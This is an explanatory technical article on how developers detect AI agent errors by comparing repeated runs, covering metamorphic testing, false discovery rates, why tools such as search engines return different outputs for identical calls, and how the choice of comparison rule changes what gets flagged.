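# Non-determinism in tool outputs and consistency-based error checks for AI agents

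## Agents, tools and checks that compare runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling external tools (such as a web search, a database, a map service or another model) and reading their outputs. To find an agent's errors before users do, developers often use a consistency check, in which they run the agent several times under conditions where the results should agree and flag a possible error when they do not. They can do this without knowing the right answer. But many tools are non-deterministic, meaning that they can return different outputs for identical requests, so a search engine that reorders its results can make an agent that works correctly look faulty. The check also misses errors that an agent repeats in every run.

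### One run of an agent

A developer first gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the form of input it accepts. A run then starts with the user's request and ends with the model's final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models output a structured request with a tool's name and a set of arguments, which together make up a tool call. The model cannot execute anything itself, so software around it carries out the operation and adds the output to the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or writes its final answer. It never receives the tool's code, so it has only the description and the outputs to go on.

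Suppose the agent has a single tool, a map search that accepts free text, and a user wants grocery shops near San Jose. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, a method for testing tool documentation, put this request to an agent in four wordings:

| Wording of the request | Query sent to the map tool | Tool output | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find grocery store near San Jose | grocery store near San Jose | 0 results | No grocery stores found |
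| Find supermarket near SJ USA | supermarket near San Jose, USA | 10 results, Safeway and Whole Foods Market among them | A list of supermarkets |
| Find food market near San Jose California | food market near San Jose California | 0 results | No food markets found |
| Find grocery market near SJ CA | grocery market near San Jose, CA | 0 results | No grocery markets found |

San Jose has plenty of grocery shops, so three of the four answers are wrong. The tool caused these errors. Its code searches for buildings if the query contains "supermarket", "coffee shop", "library" or "office", and for natural features otherwise, but the description given to the model omits this rule. The agent acted reasonably in all four runs, passing on roughly what the user wrote and reporting the output.

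*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and that an early reasoning error can spread through all the later ones. It calls the full record of a run, with its reasoning, tool calls and outputs, the trajectory.

### The oracle problem

A tester with a list of San Jose's grocery shops could detect an error from a single bad run. Software engineers call such a source of right answers an oracle. It might be a known answer, a rule or another model. The oracle problem is that often no oracle exists, or none is practical to use. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a perfect oracle, which they call the ground truth, but acknowledge that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

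Language models make the problem worse. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that failures can be rare and sensitive to phrasing, so confidence may require tests on millions of inputs, far more than people can label by hand. A team that builds on a pre-trained model usually has no labelled data left over from training either. Labellers might also disagree, because the same query can have several acceptable answers, and Huo and colleagues add that acceptability can depend on who is asking. Even the grocery request is mildly ambiguous, since someone has to decide what distance counts as near and whether to include corner shops.

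Comparing runs can reveal an error even when the correct answer is unknown. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. So the tester runs the program both ways, and if the two distances differ, at least one of them is wrong. Testers now call this kind of rule, which links the inputs and outputs of several runs, a metamorphic relation. The matching rule for an agent is that synonymous prompts, which ask for the same thing in different words, should lead to the same result.

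Researchers later made similar comparisons with language models. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question and took the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used sampling to detect false statements. They drew 20 further responses to the same prompt and scored each sentence of the original response by how well the new ones supported it.

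### An assumption in two halves

All of these methods rely, to different degrees, on the idea that sound behaviour is more consistent than faulty behaviour. Manakul and colleagues expected a model's samples to repeat facts it had learned but diverge on facts it had invented. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

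A small calculation shows why to expect this. Suppose a question has one right answer, two independent runs each have a 0.7 chance of reaching it, and wrong runs are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Both runs are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.009. When they agree, they are therefore correct about 98% of the time. If every wrong run gives the same answer instead, the chance of agreeing on it rises to 0.09, and runs that agree are correct only 84% of the time. San Jose is closer to this second case, because an empty search result looks the same whatever caused it. It is also doubtful that the runs there are independent, since they all share one model, one tool and one misleading description.

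The assumption contains two claims, and neither follows from the other.

One claim is that disagreement implies fault. For the shortest path this holds by mathematics. It stops holding when two different results can both be right, or when something other than the agent changed between the runs. If the map tool returned Safeway first on one call and Trader Joe's first on the next, two sound runs could produce two different lists. (Measured cases of identical calls with different outputs are not hard to find.)

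Metamorphic testing never needed the other claim, that agreement implies correctness. Chen and colleagues observed that when a program checker, a related device for verifying outputs, rejects an output, that output is definitely wrong, but an accepted output may still be wrong. Many newer detectors do need the claim, as Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call it a "self-consistent error" when a model repeats equivalent wrong answers across samples. For an agent, a consistent error is a wrong result that recurs in every run. The grocery request would produce one without the "supermarket" wording, because the remaining three runs all agree that San Jose has no grocery shops.

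*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by agents on four models and counts the distinct sequences of actions each task produced. Agents were right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model, on tasks with at most two sequences, compared with 41–65% on tasks with four or more. Consistency therefore somewhat predicts correctness, but flagging every task in the inconsistent group would also have flagged many correct answers. The pattern reversed on hard tasks, where 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour ended in a wrong answer. Task difficulty also confounds the overall gap, because easy tasks tend to produce both consistent behaviour and right answers.

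### What a check varies

The simplest check reruns the same agent on the same request. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does this with 19 tasks and ten simulated tools. The tools always return the same output for the same call, so any difference between runs comes from the model. With live tools, differences could also come from changes in the tools' outputs.

A check can also vary the wording, as in the San Jose example. This finds faults that repetition misses. If the tester had repeated "Find grocery store near San Jose" a hundred times, the tool's keyword rule would have returned nothing each time. But rewording can also mislead the check, because it may change the meaning. A "food market" might be a hall of street-food stalls, in which case a different answer would be correct.

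*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a set of simulated tasks in areas such as scheduling and travel booking, treats repetition and rewording separately. Agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs on the original requests and 88.1% on the more heavily altered ones, where Gupta had also added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Gupta could count successes because each task came with a rule for the correct outcome (an oracle). Without that rule, a tester would have seen some runs diverge without knowing which were correct.

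The third thing a tester can vary is the model, by giving the same request to agents built on different models and comparing what they do. Software engineers call comparing several implementations on the same input differential testing. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), a study of how document formats affect language model output, distinguishes it from metamorphic testing, which changes the input and keeps the system fixed. Another model may not share the first one's misconceptions. But if both agents call the same map tool, its keyword rule applies to both, and they can agree on an empty result.

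### Where a check compares

Two runs offer several places to look for a difference, and the four San Jose runs give a different picture at each of them.

| Place of comparison | What ought to match | The four San Jose runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The inputs that the agent sent to the tool | Four different strings |
| Tool outputs | What the tool returned | Three empty results, one list of ten shops |
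| Final answers | What the agent told the user | Three reports of no shops, one list |
| End state | The condition of outside systems after the run | Identical, because a search changes nothing |

An advantage of comparing arguments is that the agent chooses those of its first call before any tool has returned anything, so variation in tool outputs cannot have affected them. But the comparison also picks up harmless differences, such as "San Jose, CA" and "San Jose California" for the same city. Variation in a tool affects its outputs most directly. Final answers matter most to the user, but they are free text, and two runs will seldom phrase the same finding identically.

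Comparing end states avoids the phrasing problem for agents that change something. Gupta's travel tasks check whether the reservation has the status "confirmed" and the right passenger's name, however the agent got there. This comparison is useless for an agent that only looks things up, as the last row of the table shows.

Each of these comparisons also needs a comparison rule for deciding whether two results count as the same. A strict rule might require identical text, while a loose one might treat two lists as the same if they share most of their shops.

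### False positives, false negatives and the false discovery rate

A check has four possible outcomes, because it may or may not raise a flag and the thing being tested may or may not have a fault.

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flag raised | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| No flag | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

A false positive is a flag where there is no fault, and a false negative is a fault that the check does not flag. The false discovery rate is the share of all flags that are false positives:

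FDR = FP ÷ (FP + TP)

The false discovery rate is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, FP ÷ (FP + TN), which is the share of sound cases that get a flag. The two can differ widely. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) tested a tool that looks for mismatches between the documentation of Java programs and their behaviour, partly by asking a language model the same question repeatedly and in negated form. Half of the 9,482 cases were faulty. Of the tool's flags, 72% were right, and it flagged 48% of the faults. That works out at roughly 2,280 true positives, 890 false positives, 2,460 false negatives and 3,860 true negatives, which gives a false discovery rate of 28% and a false positive rate of 19%.

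Few real collections of cases are half faulty. Suppose the same tool were run on 1,000 cases, 50 of them faulty, and flagged faulty and sound cases at the same rates as before. It would correctly flag 24 of the faulty cases and wrongly flag about 177 of the 950 sound ones, a false discovery rate of 88%. The false discovery rate from one test set is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in another where faults are rarer.

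The false discovery rate is also easier to measure than the number of false negatives, because people only have to inspect the flags. After running about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, Terragni's group examined 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% of them to be real faults, which puts the false discovery rate near 38%. To count false negatives, people have to inspect cases that raised no flag and supply the correct answers, which the check was meant to do without.

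All of these counts depend on what the tester is testing. Flagging the disagreement among the four San Jose runs is a true positive if the test is of the map tool and its description, but a false positive if it is of the model's ability to choose sensible queries and report the results faithfully.

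## Why identical tool calls return different results

The map tool in the San Jose example at least returned the same output for repeated queries. Many other tools return different outputs for identical calls, even when both the tool and the agent are working correctly.

### Defining a non-deterministic tool

Let P(y | x) be the probability that a tool call x returns the output y. A tool is deterministic if every call has only one possible output, so P(y | x) = 1 for that output. It is non-deterministic if at least one call has two or more possible outputs.

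The definition does not require any randomness inside the tool. Many tools compute their output by fixed rules, but from more inputs than the call contains. These hidden inputs might include the time, the contents of a database, the caller's account or location, the server that handles the request, how busy the service is, and a random seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" numbers). If h stands for all of them together, the tool is a function y = f(x, h), and

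P(y | x) = the total probability of the values of h for which f(x, h) = y

Suppose a map service runs on two servers. One has a current list of ten grocery shops in San Jose, and the other has an old list of nine. Each server always returns its own list, but if 70% of calls go to the current server, a caller gets ten shops with probability 0.7 and nine with probability 0.3. Two independent calls return the same list with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

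Two "identical" calls are identical only in what the caller sent. A stricter definition would also hold the hidden inputs fixed. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the settings in which agents work, calls an environment deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Each of the two map servers is deterministic by this definition. But the survey classes the live web as non-deterministic in practice, because nobody can model everything that determines what a site will show next. Someone who compares runs has the same difficulty, since they can't tell an unseen update from a random draw.

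Identifying a tool's hidden inputs is useful because a caller can sometimes turn one into an argument. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. Its web search tool accepts an optional location and language. If the agent leaves these out and the search service guesses them from the caller's network address, the same query can return different results in Zurich and San Jose. Supplying them should remove that source of variation.

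The figure of 0.58 also assumes that each call is assigned a server independently. A real service might send one caller to the same server for an hour, so repeated calls within that hour would return the same result, but a call the next morning might return a different one. P(y | x) therefore depends on the period and pattern of use, and an estimate from ten quick repeats can miss the effect of any input that changes slowly.

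### A clock, a die, a share price and a seat

A clock tool takes no arguments and returns a new time on each call, so it is non-deterministic under the definition. This classification is right for a consistency check, even though a clock is highly predictable. An agent that works out how long a shop will stay open should give different answers at 4 pm and 5 pm, and the clock would be faulty if it returned the same time at both.

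A tool that rolls a six-sided die returns each face with probability 1/6, so two calls agree one time in six. Most programs compute the roll from a seed, which is a hidden input, like the time that a clock tool reads. Anyone who knows when a call happened can check the clock's output afterwards, but no comparable fact shows whether a single roll was right. If the tool accepts the seed as an argument, the same call always returns the same roll, which makes the tool deterministic.

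A tool that looks up a company's current share price returns different results from second to second while the market is open but the same result while it is closed, so someone who tested it only on a Saturday would conclude that it was deterministic. A version that takes a date and returns that day's closing price should give the same figure on every call, unless the provider later corrects its data.

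The booking tool fits the definition least well. A call to book seat 14C succeeds, and the identical call a minute later reports that the seat is taken. No single distribution P(y | x) describes this, because the outcome depends on the order of the calls. The hidden input is the airline's database, which the successful call changed. The tool is deterministic by Li and colleagues' definition, and its results would stop varying if the tester restored the database before each run. For tools that change state, the distribution therefore has to depend on earlier calls as well as on the arguments.

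### Telling the tool's variation from the agent's

Huo and colleagues observe that when an agent fails a test, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, the model's sampling, the environment or some mixture of these.

The model itself introduces a good deal of variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measured this variation using simulated tools that never varied. On a scale where 1 means that all runs used the same tools in the same order, the average was 0.87. The overlap in arguments was 0.69, and the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. So two differently worded final answers are very weak evidence that a tool varied.

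The records of the two runs are more informative. A tester can lay them side by side and look for the earliest step at which they differ:

| Earliest difference between the records | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Same arguments, different outputs | The tool varied |
| Different tools or arguments, after identical outputs so far | The model chose a different call |
| Same calls and outputs throughout, different final answers | The model worded or judged the answer differently |
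| Same arguments, but an error message in one run | The tool failed intermittently |

The four San Jose runs belong in the second row because the agent sent four different queries, so they are not evidence of whether the map tool is deterministic.

Only the earliest difference between two runs can show whether the tool or the model made them diverge. If a search returns different pages at step two, the agent may send different arguments at step three because of the tool. The model can also cause the first difference. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 60% of initial divergences came within the first two steps, with tools that could not have caused them. Once the arguments differ, the records no longer show whether the tool would have returned the same result for the same call. Sending the tool a fixed set of calls repeatedly, without the agent, tests this directly.

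Variation from the model's inference is easy to confuse with variation from its tools. Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice with their search tools on 300 questions from the 2Wiki dataset, and its final answers differed on 29.3% of them. They classify this as variation from the model's inference, but some of it may come from the tools unless the searches returned the same results both times.

Occasional failures make a tool non-deterministic, because the error becomes one more possible output. A tool that fails on every call is broken but consistent. This happened while Shao and colleagues were training their agent, when they accidentally ran out of credits with their search provider and the search tool returned only errors for a while. Occasional failures do the most harm when the tool returns an empty list instead of an error message, because the agent then has no sign that anything failed.

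### Where the variation comes from

Some tools draw random numbers to produce their output. A delivery tool might simulate 1,000 trips and report the share that arrive late. If the true share is 12%, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000), or about one percentage point, so one call might report 11.2% and the next 12.9%. Both are reasonable estimates, and using the same random seed for both calls would make them equal.

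Approximate search can return different results after the operator rebuilds the index. To search millions of documents quickly, a tool may sort them into clusters and look only in the few closest to the query. The sorting often starts from random points, so a rebuild can move a relevant document near the edge of one cluster into another that the search skips, even though neither the document nor the query has changed.

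A tool can also contain a language model. DR Tulu's browsing tool passes long web pages to a small model, Qwen3-8B, for summarising, so the agent may receive two different summaries of an unchanged page. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that the output of models run on a provider's servers can vary even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. *STALE* (2026), a study of whether agents notice that their memories are out of date, lists batching (processing several requests together) among the reasons a fixed prompt can get different responses.

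When a provider processes several users' requests together (batching), the output of one request can depend on how many others are in the batch. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round, the order can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one scores higher, and the rest of the output then follows from different text.

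The effect may be small for a short, constrained output. Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same answers to 300 2Wiki questions twice, and it marked 203 correct the first time (67.67%) and 199 the second (66.33%). At least four verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

Other tools return different results because their data changes. If a map service adds a new shop at 10:00, a call at 9:59 returns ten shops and a call at 10:01 returns eleven, and each list is correct when it is returned. If the service keeps two copies of its index, the update might reach copy A at 10:00 but copy B only at 10:05. Between those times, the output depends on which copy handles the call, so three calls in a row might return eleven shops, then ten, then eleven again. When the output switches back and forth like this, the cause may be unsynchronised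 copies or sampling, because a single change to the data would otherwise make it switch only once.

Differences in response time can change a tool's output even when the data haven't changed. For example, the map tool might query two shop directories at once and add each one's results to the list as they arrive. Directory A has six shops and directory B has seven others. If the tool returns all thirteen, only their order depends on which directory is faster. If it keeps only the first ten, the agent receives six shops from A and four from B when A is faster, but three from A and seven from B when B is faster.

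Add a time limit and a whole directory can drop out. If the tool waits two seconds and directory B needs 1.8 seconds at night but 2.3 at noon, B's shops disappear from the list every lunchtime, probably without an error message. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, give a similar warning. Someone who estimates a system's noise only in the evenings, when traffic is low, may miss variation that appears when the system splits a request into parts and processes them separately under heavier load. (Timeouts are worse for tools that act, since a booking can go through and still report an error.)

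Testing an agent with many simultaneous runs can itself cause results to differ, because the runs may together exceed a rate limit. Suppose a service accepts 60 calls a minute, and a tester starts ten runs at once, each making eight calls in the first minute. The service rejects 20 of the 80 calls. Some runs get complete results and others do not, so the check flags a disagreement that a single user would not have seen.

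An earlier run can also leave something behind. In its first run, a scheduling agent books a meeting at noon. In its second run the calendar tool reports that noon is occupied, so the agent proposes one o'clock. The two runs disagree because nobody cleared the calendar. Caches, which store recent outputs and return them for repeated calls, have the opposite effect. DR Tulu's software for calling tools includes one. Repeats that go through a cache can agree perfectly while the live service varies, so a tester who wants to know how much a tool varies has to bypass it. (Replay uses the same effect on purpose.)

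Finally, some outputs contain fields that change by design. A map tool might attach a request number and the time of the call to each list of shops. An exact text comparison would never find two outputs equal, even if the shops were the same. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) separates this sort of technical non-determinism from differences that matter to the process using the result. By the definition above, though, such a tool is fully non-deterministic, and a comparison rule is needed to classify the difference as harmless.

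### How much search tools vary

The most useful published measurements are of search tools. The problem is older than language model agents. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (Nakov, 2007) used search engine hit counts to estimate how common phrases were. The counts varied between engines and over time, which sometimes changed the paper's results noticeably, though generally not by a statistically significant amount.

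Shao and colleagues tested Google with 100 queries of the kind an agent sends. They issued each query twice, about a week apart, and for comparison also issued pairs of calls at nearly the same time. They counted how many snippets (the short extracts a search engine returns for each page) appeared in both lists, and how many appeared at the same rank.

| Snippets compared | In both lists, short interval | At the same rank, short interval | In both lists, one week | At the same rank, one week |
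|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top 3 | 2.53 | 2.35 | 2.04 | 1.71 |
| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.48 | 3.34 | 2.22 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 5.64 | 6.01 | 2.93 |

Even when the calls were almost simultaneous, the top snippet changed for 12% of queries, and an average of 2.33 of the top ten differed. The web cannot have changed much between those calls, so this variation must come mainly from the search service, perhaps through sampling or copies that are out of sync. After a week, about four of the top ten differed, which suggests that more than half of that difference was already present in near-simultaneous calls. This estimate is rough because the immediate variation and the changes over the week may not simply add together. With 100 queries, the standard error on the top-snippet figures is about three to four percentage points.

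In one of their examples, two searches about E. Howard Hunt, an American intelligence officer who also wrote spy novels, both returned Wikipedia first and an article on his life as a spy fifth. Between them, one list had Amazon, Fantastic Fiction and Goodreads, and the other had Goodreads, Amazon and Fantastic Fiction. The two Amazon links led to different pages about Hunt, so four of the five results recurred, two of them at the same rank. An agent looking for Hunt's date of birth would have found it in the top snippet of either list.

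Other studies report Jaccard overlap, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten that share 7.67 items contain 12.33 distinct ones, so Google's short-interval overlap is about 0.62. After a week it is about 0.43.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result for Bing in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*. They repeated an automatic fact-checking system's searches after one week and after two months, and the overlap with the original results was 0.48 and then 0.30. The system discarded pages dated later than the political claim it was checking, so newly published pages can explain little of the difference. Changes in Bing's ranking or index are a more likely cause. No two rounds of searches were close together, so the study can't show how much of the difference would have appeared within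 minutes. The system's accuracy was 33.0% with the original results, 33.5% after one week and 29.5% after two months, with no statistically significant change. But the test used only 200 claims, so it could easily have missed a real effect as large as the drop after two months, when the system got seven fewer claims right than it had originally.

An agent may also call a generative search tool, which retrieves sources and has a language model write an answer from them. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a tool of this kind that draws on Reddit discussions. They sent it the same 10,000 queries three times, about five hours apart. They kept the interval short to limit changes to the index from new posts and votes, but some could still have occurred.

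For questions from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts, and 27.2% of queries returned the same posts in all three runs. The median overlap was 0.60. When the posts were not identical, they were usually very different, with a median overlap of 0.26. Results were less stable for questions from small communities, where 24.6% of pairs matched exactly, 11.6% of queries matched in all three runs, and the median overlap was 0.43.

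These figures fit a simple model in which each run has a 65% chance of retrieving one usual set of posts and otherwise retrieves a set that does not recur. Two runs would then match with probability 0.65² ≈ 0.42, and all three with probability 0.65³ ≈ 0.27. For small communities, a 50% chance gives 0.25 and 0.125. A retrieval step that sometimes times out could produce this pattern, although the fit does not identify the cause.

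Goyal and colleagues also conclude that essentially all the variation comes from retrieval and that the writing step is close to deterministic. For large communities, the two answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of the pairs of runs that retrieved the same posts, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs that retrieved different posts. However, a cache that sometimes returned a whole stored answer would produce much the same pattern. They state that the system answers each query afresh, but they studied it from outside.

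In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent 32 German prompts to each of four AI search engines (ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity) every day for about 45 days, with some gaps, and compared the sources cited in the answers. From one day to the next, the average overlap was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the topic. (If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.35 means that they share about half their sources.) They then repeated each prompt up to ten times in succession and compared runs no more than 24 hours apart. The overlap was between 0.32 and 0.43, practically the same as from day to day.

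Schulte and colleagues infer that most of the instability does not come from change over time, which seems plausible because an extra day made so little difference. The inference would be more convincing if the repeats had all been minutes apart, because the 24-hour limit allows pairs nearly as far apart as the daily ones. They attribute the instability that time does not explain largely to the language model's randomness, but their design cannot separate the effect of the model's choices from that of the search results it received. The distinction hardly matters for an agent that calls such an engine as a tool, because both make the output vary.

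For repeats within 24 hours, average overlap was 0.51 for Gemini, 0.32 for Google AI Mode, 0.28 for Perplexity and 0.23 for ChatGPT. These averages exclude runs that cited no sources, and only 42% of ChatGPT's runs cited any. An agent that relied on ChatGPT's citations would therefore face more variation than the 0.23 average reflects, because it would sometimes receive no sources.

| Tool | Time between calls | Jaccard overlap | What could have changed |
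|---|---|---|---|
| Google, top ten snippets | Nearly none | About 0.62 | Almost only the service's own randomness |
| Google, top ten snippets | One week | About 0.43 | Randomness, the web and the index |
| Bing, pages older than the claim | One week | 0.48 | Randomness and the index |
| Bing, pages older than the claim | Two months | 0.30 | Randomness and the index |
| Reddit Answers, posts retrieved | About five hours | 0.60 for large communities, 0.43 for small (medians) | Mostly randomness, with a few hours of new posts and votes |
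| Four AI search engines, sources cited | Up to 24 hours | 0.32–0.43 | Mostly randomness, with up to a day of change |
| Four AI search engines, sources cited | One day | 0.34–0.42 | Randomness and a day of change |

The lower figures for the AI search engines do not prove that they search less consistently than Google. Google's lists contain everything in its top ten, while an AI search engine cites only the sources its model selects. Two runs could retrieve the same ten pages and still score an overlap of zero if each cited a different three.

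## What counts as the same result

Every consistency check has a comparison rule, even if the developer never chose one, in which case it is usually exact equality of text. Let m(y, y′) be 1 if the rule treats the outputs y and y′ as the same, and 0 if it does not. When two runs independently send a tool the same call x and the check compares the outputs,

P(flag) = the sum of P(y | x) × P(y′ | x) over all pairs with m(y, y′) = 0

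Two independent calls to the map service with two servers return different lists 42% of the time, so exact comparison flags 42% of pairs. If the service also adds a unique request number to each output, exact comparison flags every pair. A rule that accepts an overlap of 0.8 or more flags none, if the old list contains nine of the ten current shops. The share of pairs flagged can therefore change with the comparison rule even when the tool and the agent stay the same.

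### Six rules for one pair of lists

Suppose two runs of an agent ask a map tool for five supermarkets near San Jose, with the same arguments, and receive these outputs:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 4417 | 4431 |
| 1 | Safeway | Whole Foods Market |
| 2 | Whole Foods Market | Safeway |
| 3 | Trader Joe's | Trader Joe's |
| 4 | Lucky | Lucky |
| 5 | Grocery Outlet | Smart & Final |

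Assume that all six shops are open and close enough. Neither output is wrong, so a flag would be a false positive. The common rules, roughly from strict to loose, treat the pair as follows:

| Rule | Verdict on the pair | A harmless difference it still flags | A real fault it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Different | A new request number | An empty list that the tool wrongly returns both times |
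| Text after removing volatile fields and sorting | Different | One good shop in place of another | The farthest shop listed first when the user wanted the nearest |
| Overlap of at least 0.6 | Same | Two lists of good shops, drawn from fifty, with few in common | A closed shop in place of an open one |
| Same meaning, as judged by a model | Depends on the judge's instructions | A second list that adds five more good shops | One list of shops in San José, Costa Rica, if the judge notices only the city's name |
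| Same sequence of tools | Same | A repeated call after a timeout | A query without the word "supermarket", which finds nothing |
| Same end state | Same | A different reference number on the same booking | Any wrong answer from an agent that only looks things up |

Only the top three rules are strictly nested. Khatchadourian (2026) explains in *Replayable Financial Agents* that if one representation of a run can be computed from a richer one, agreement on the richer one guarantees agreement on the other. The sorted list can be computed from the full text, and the overlap from the sorted lists. But a sequence of tool names does not determine the agent's answer. When Khatchadourian had an agent handle each of 50 invented compliance alerts eight times, for three of the alerts it used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

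The rule that removes volatile fields works only if someone knows which fields can change when the thing they describe has not. In map records, even the ID can be volatile. Nominatim, a search engine for OpenStreetMap data, gives each result a place_id from its own internal database, and according to OpenStreetMap's *Place Output*, this number is not persistent. Google tells developers that one place can have several place IDs and that an ID may change over time. Matching shops by ID could therefore count the same Safeway twice. Matching by name avoids this problem but would treat separate branches of Safeway as one shop.

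Khatchadourian also warns against discarding fields just to improve an agreement score. A timestamp is usually noise, but it may be the only sign that one output came from a month-old cache.

Sorting search results before comparing them can remove a lot of variation. Shao and colleagues found that, on average, 7.67 of Google's top ten snippets appeared in both lists when they ignored rank, but only 5.64 when they required the same rank. Sorting may be safe if the agent reads all ten results, but not if it reads only the top one, because then order matters.

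An overlap threshold can be less precise than it looks. Two lists of five shops can only have an overlap of 1, 0.67, 0.43, 0.25, 0.11 or 0, for five, four, three, two, one or no shared shops. Thresholds of 0.45 and 0.65 therefore both require at least four shared shops, while a threshold of 0.7 requires all five.

### Judging meaning and parsing calls

A rule for comparing final answers has to tolerate different wording. A common method treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that read images, uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to check both implications, with instructions to ignore differences in wording or level of detail. Under this test, the two supermarket lists would count as the same result only if the model treated the fifth shop as a detail.

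Such judges make a fair number of mistakes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that several automatic methods of grouping answers agree with human annotators on roughly 80–90% of pairs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so at 85% agreement a judge would get about seven of them wrong.

A model can also judge whether two tool calls would produce the same result. The judge in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) accepts "NYC" in place of "New York" in a restaurant search. This is sensible for most tools, but it relies on an assumption about how the tool behaves. "Grocery store near San Jose" and "supermarket near San Jose, USA" mean nearly the same thing, yet the map tool returned nothing for one and ten shops for the other.

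Developers can instead write the tolerance rules by hand. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a system that generates training tasks for agents, requires the most important arguments to match strictly. It allows small differences in decimal numbers, ignores capitalization, and accepts independent calls in any order. Such rules are predictable, but someone has to decide which arguments are important.

Because tool calls have a fixed grammar, a program can also parse them and compare their structure. The parsed form (an abstract syntax tree) records the function's name and attaches each value to its argument, so differences in spacing, quotation marks and the order of named arguments don't matter. However, the comparison still treats "San Jose, CA" and "San Jose, California" as different values.

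Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, measured how much this helps. They gave eight fairly small models requests from a public benchmark and sampled ten calls per request. They grouped equivalent calls and computed the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the samples are more spread out:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k. If ten calls fall into groups of five, three and two under exact matching, H is 1.03. If the three groups differ only in spacing and argument order, parsing merges them and H falls to 0.

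Ye and colleagues then tested whether high entropy predicted a wrong call. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across all the answerable tasks, exact matching scored 0.72 and parsing 0.74. This gain is small, but parsing did better on eight of the ten sets of tasks. Judging whether one call's text implied the other's did substantially worse than exact matching, probably because that test was made for ordinary sentences. The best simple score reached 0.76 using the probability that the model had assigned to its own call, without comparing calls.

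A better rule for matching calls can make the check miss an error. In one of their examples, a model wrongly added the argument year=1882 to a call, and its samples all repeated the mistake, differing only in details such as the type of quotation mark. Exact matching would have treated some of these calls as different and raised the entropy, so it might have flagged the error, though for an irrelevant reason. Parsing correctly treats the calls as the same, so the check misses the error.

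### When A matches B and B matches C

A check on more than two runs often sorts the results into groups and flags the request if there is more than one group. This is straightforward when the rule converts each output to a standard form and tests whether the forms are equal. Equality is transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so every run belongs to exactly one group.

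Threshold rules are not transitive. Number some shops from 1 upwards, and suppose three runs return these lists:

- A: shops 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- B: shops 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
- C: shops 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

A and B share four of six distinct shops, as do B and C, so each pair has an overlap of 0.67. A and C share only three of seven, an overlap of 0.43. With a threshold of 0.6, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C.

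The groups now depend on the method of grouping, and sometimes on the order in which the runs arrive:

| Method | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each list with the first member of a group | {A, B}, {C} | {A, B, C} | {B, C}, {A} |
| Require a match with every member of a group | {A, B}, {C} | {A, B}, {C} | {B, C}, {A} |
| Join all lists connected by a chain of matches | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |

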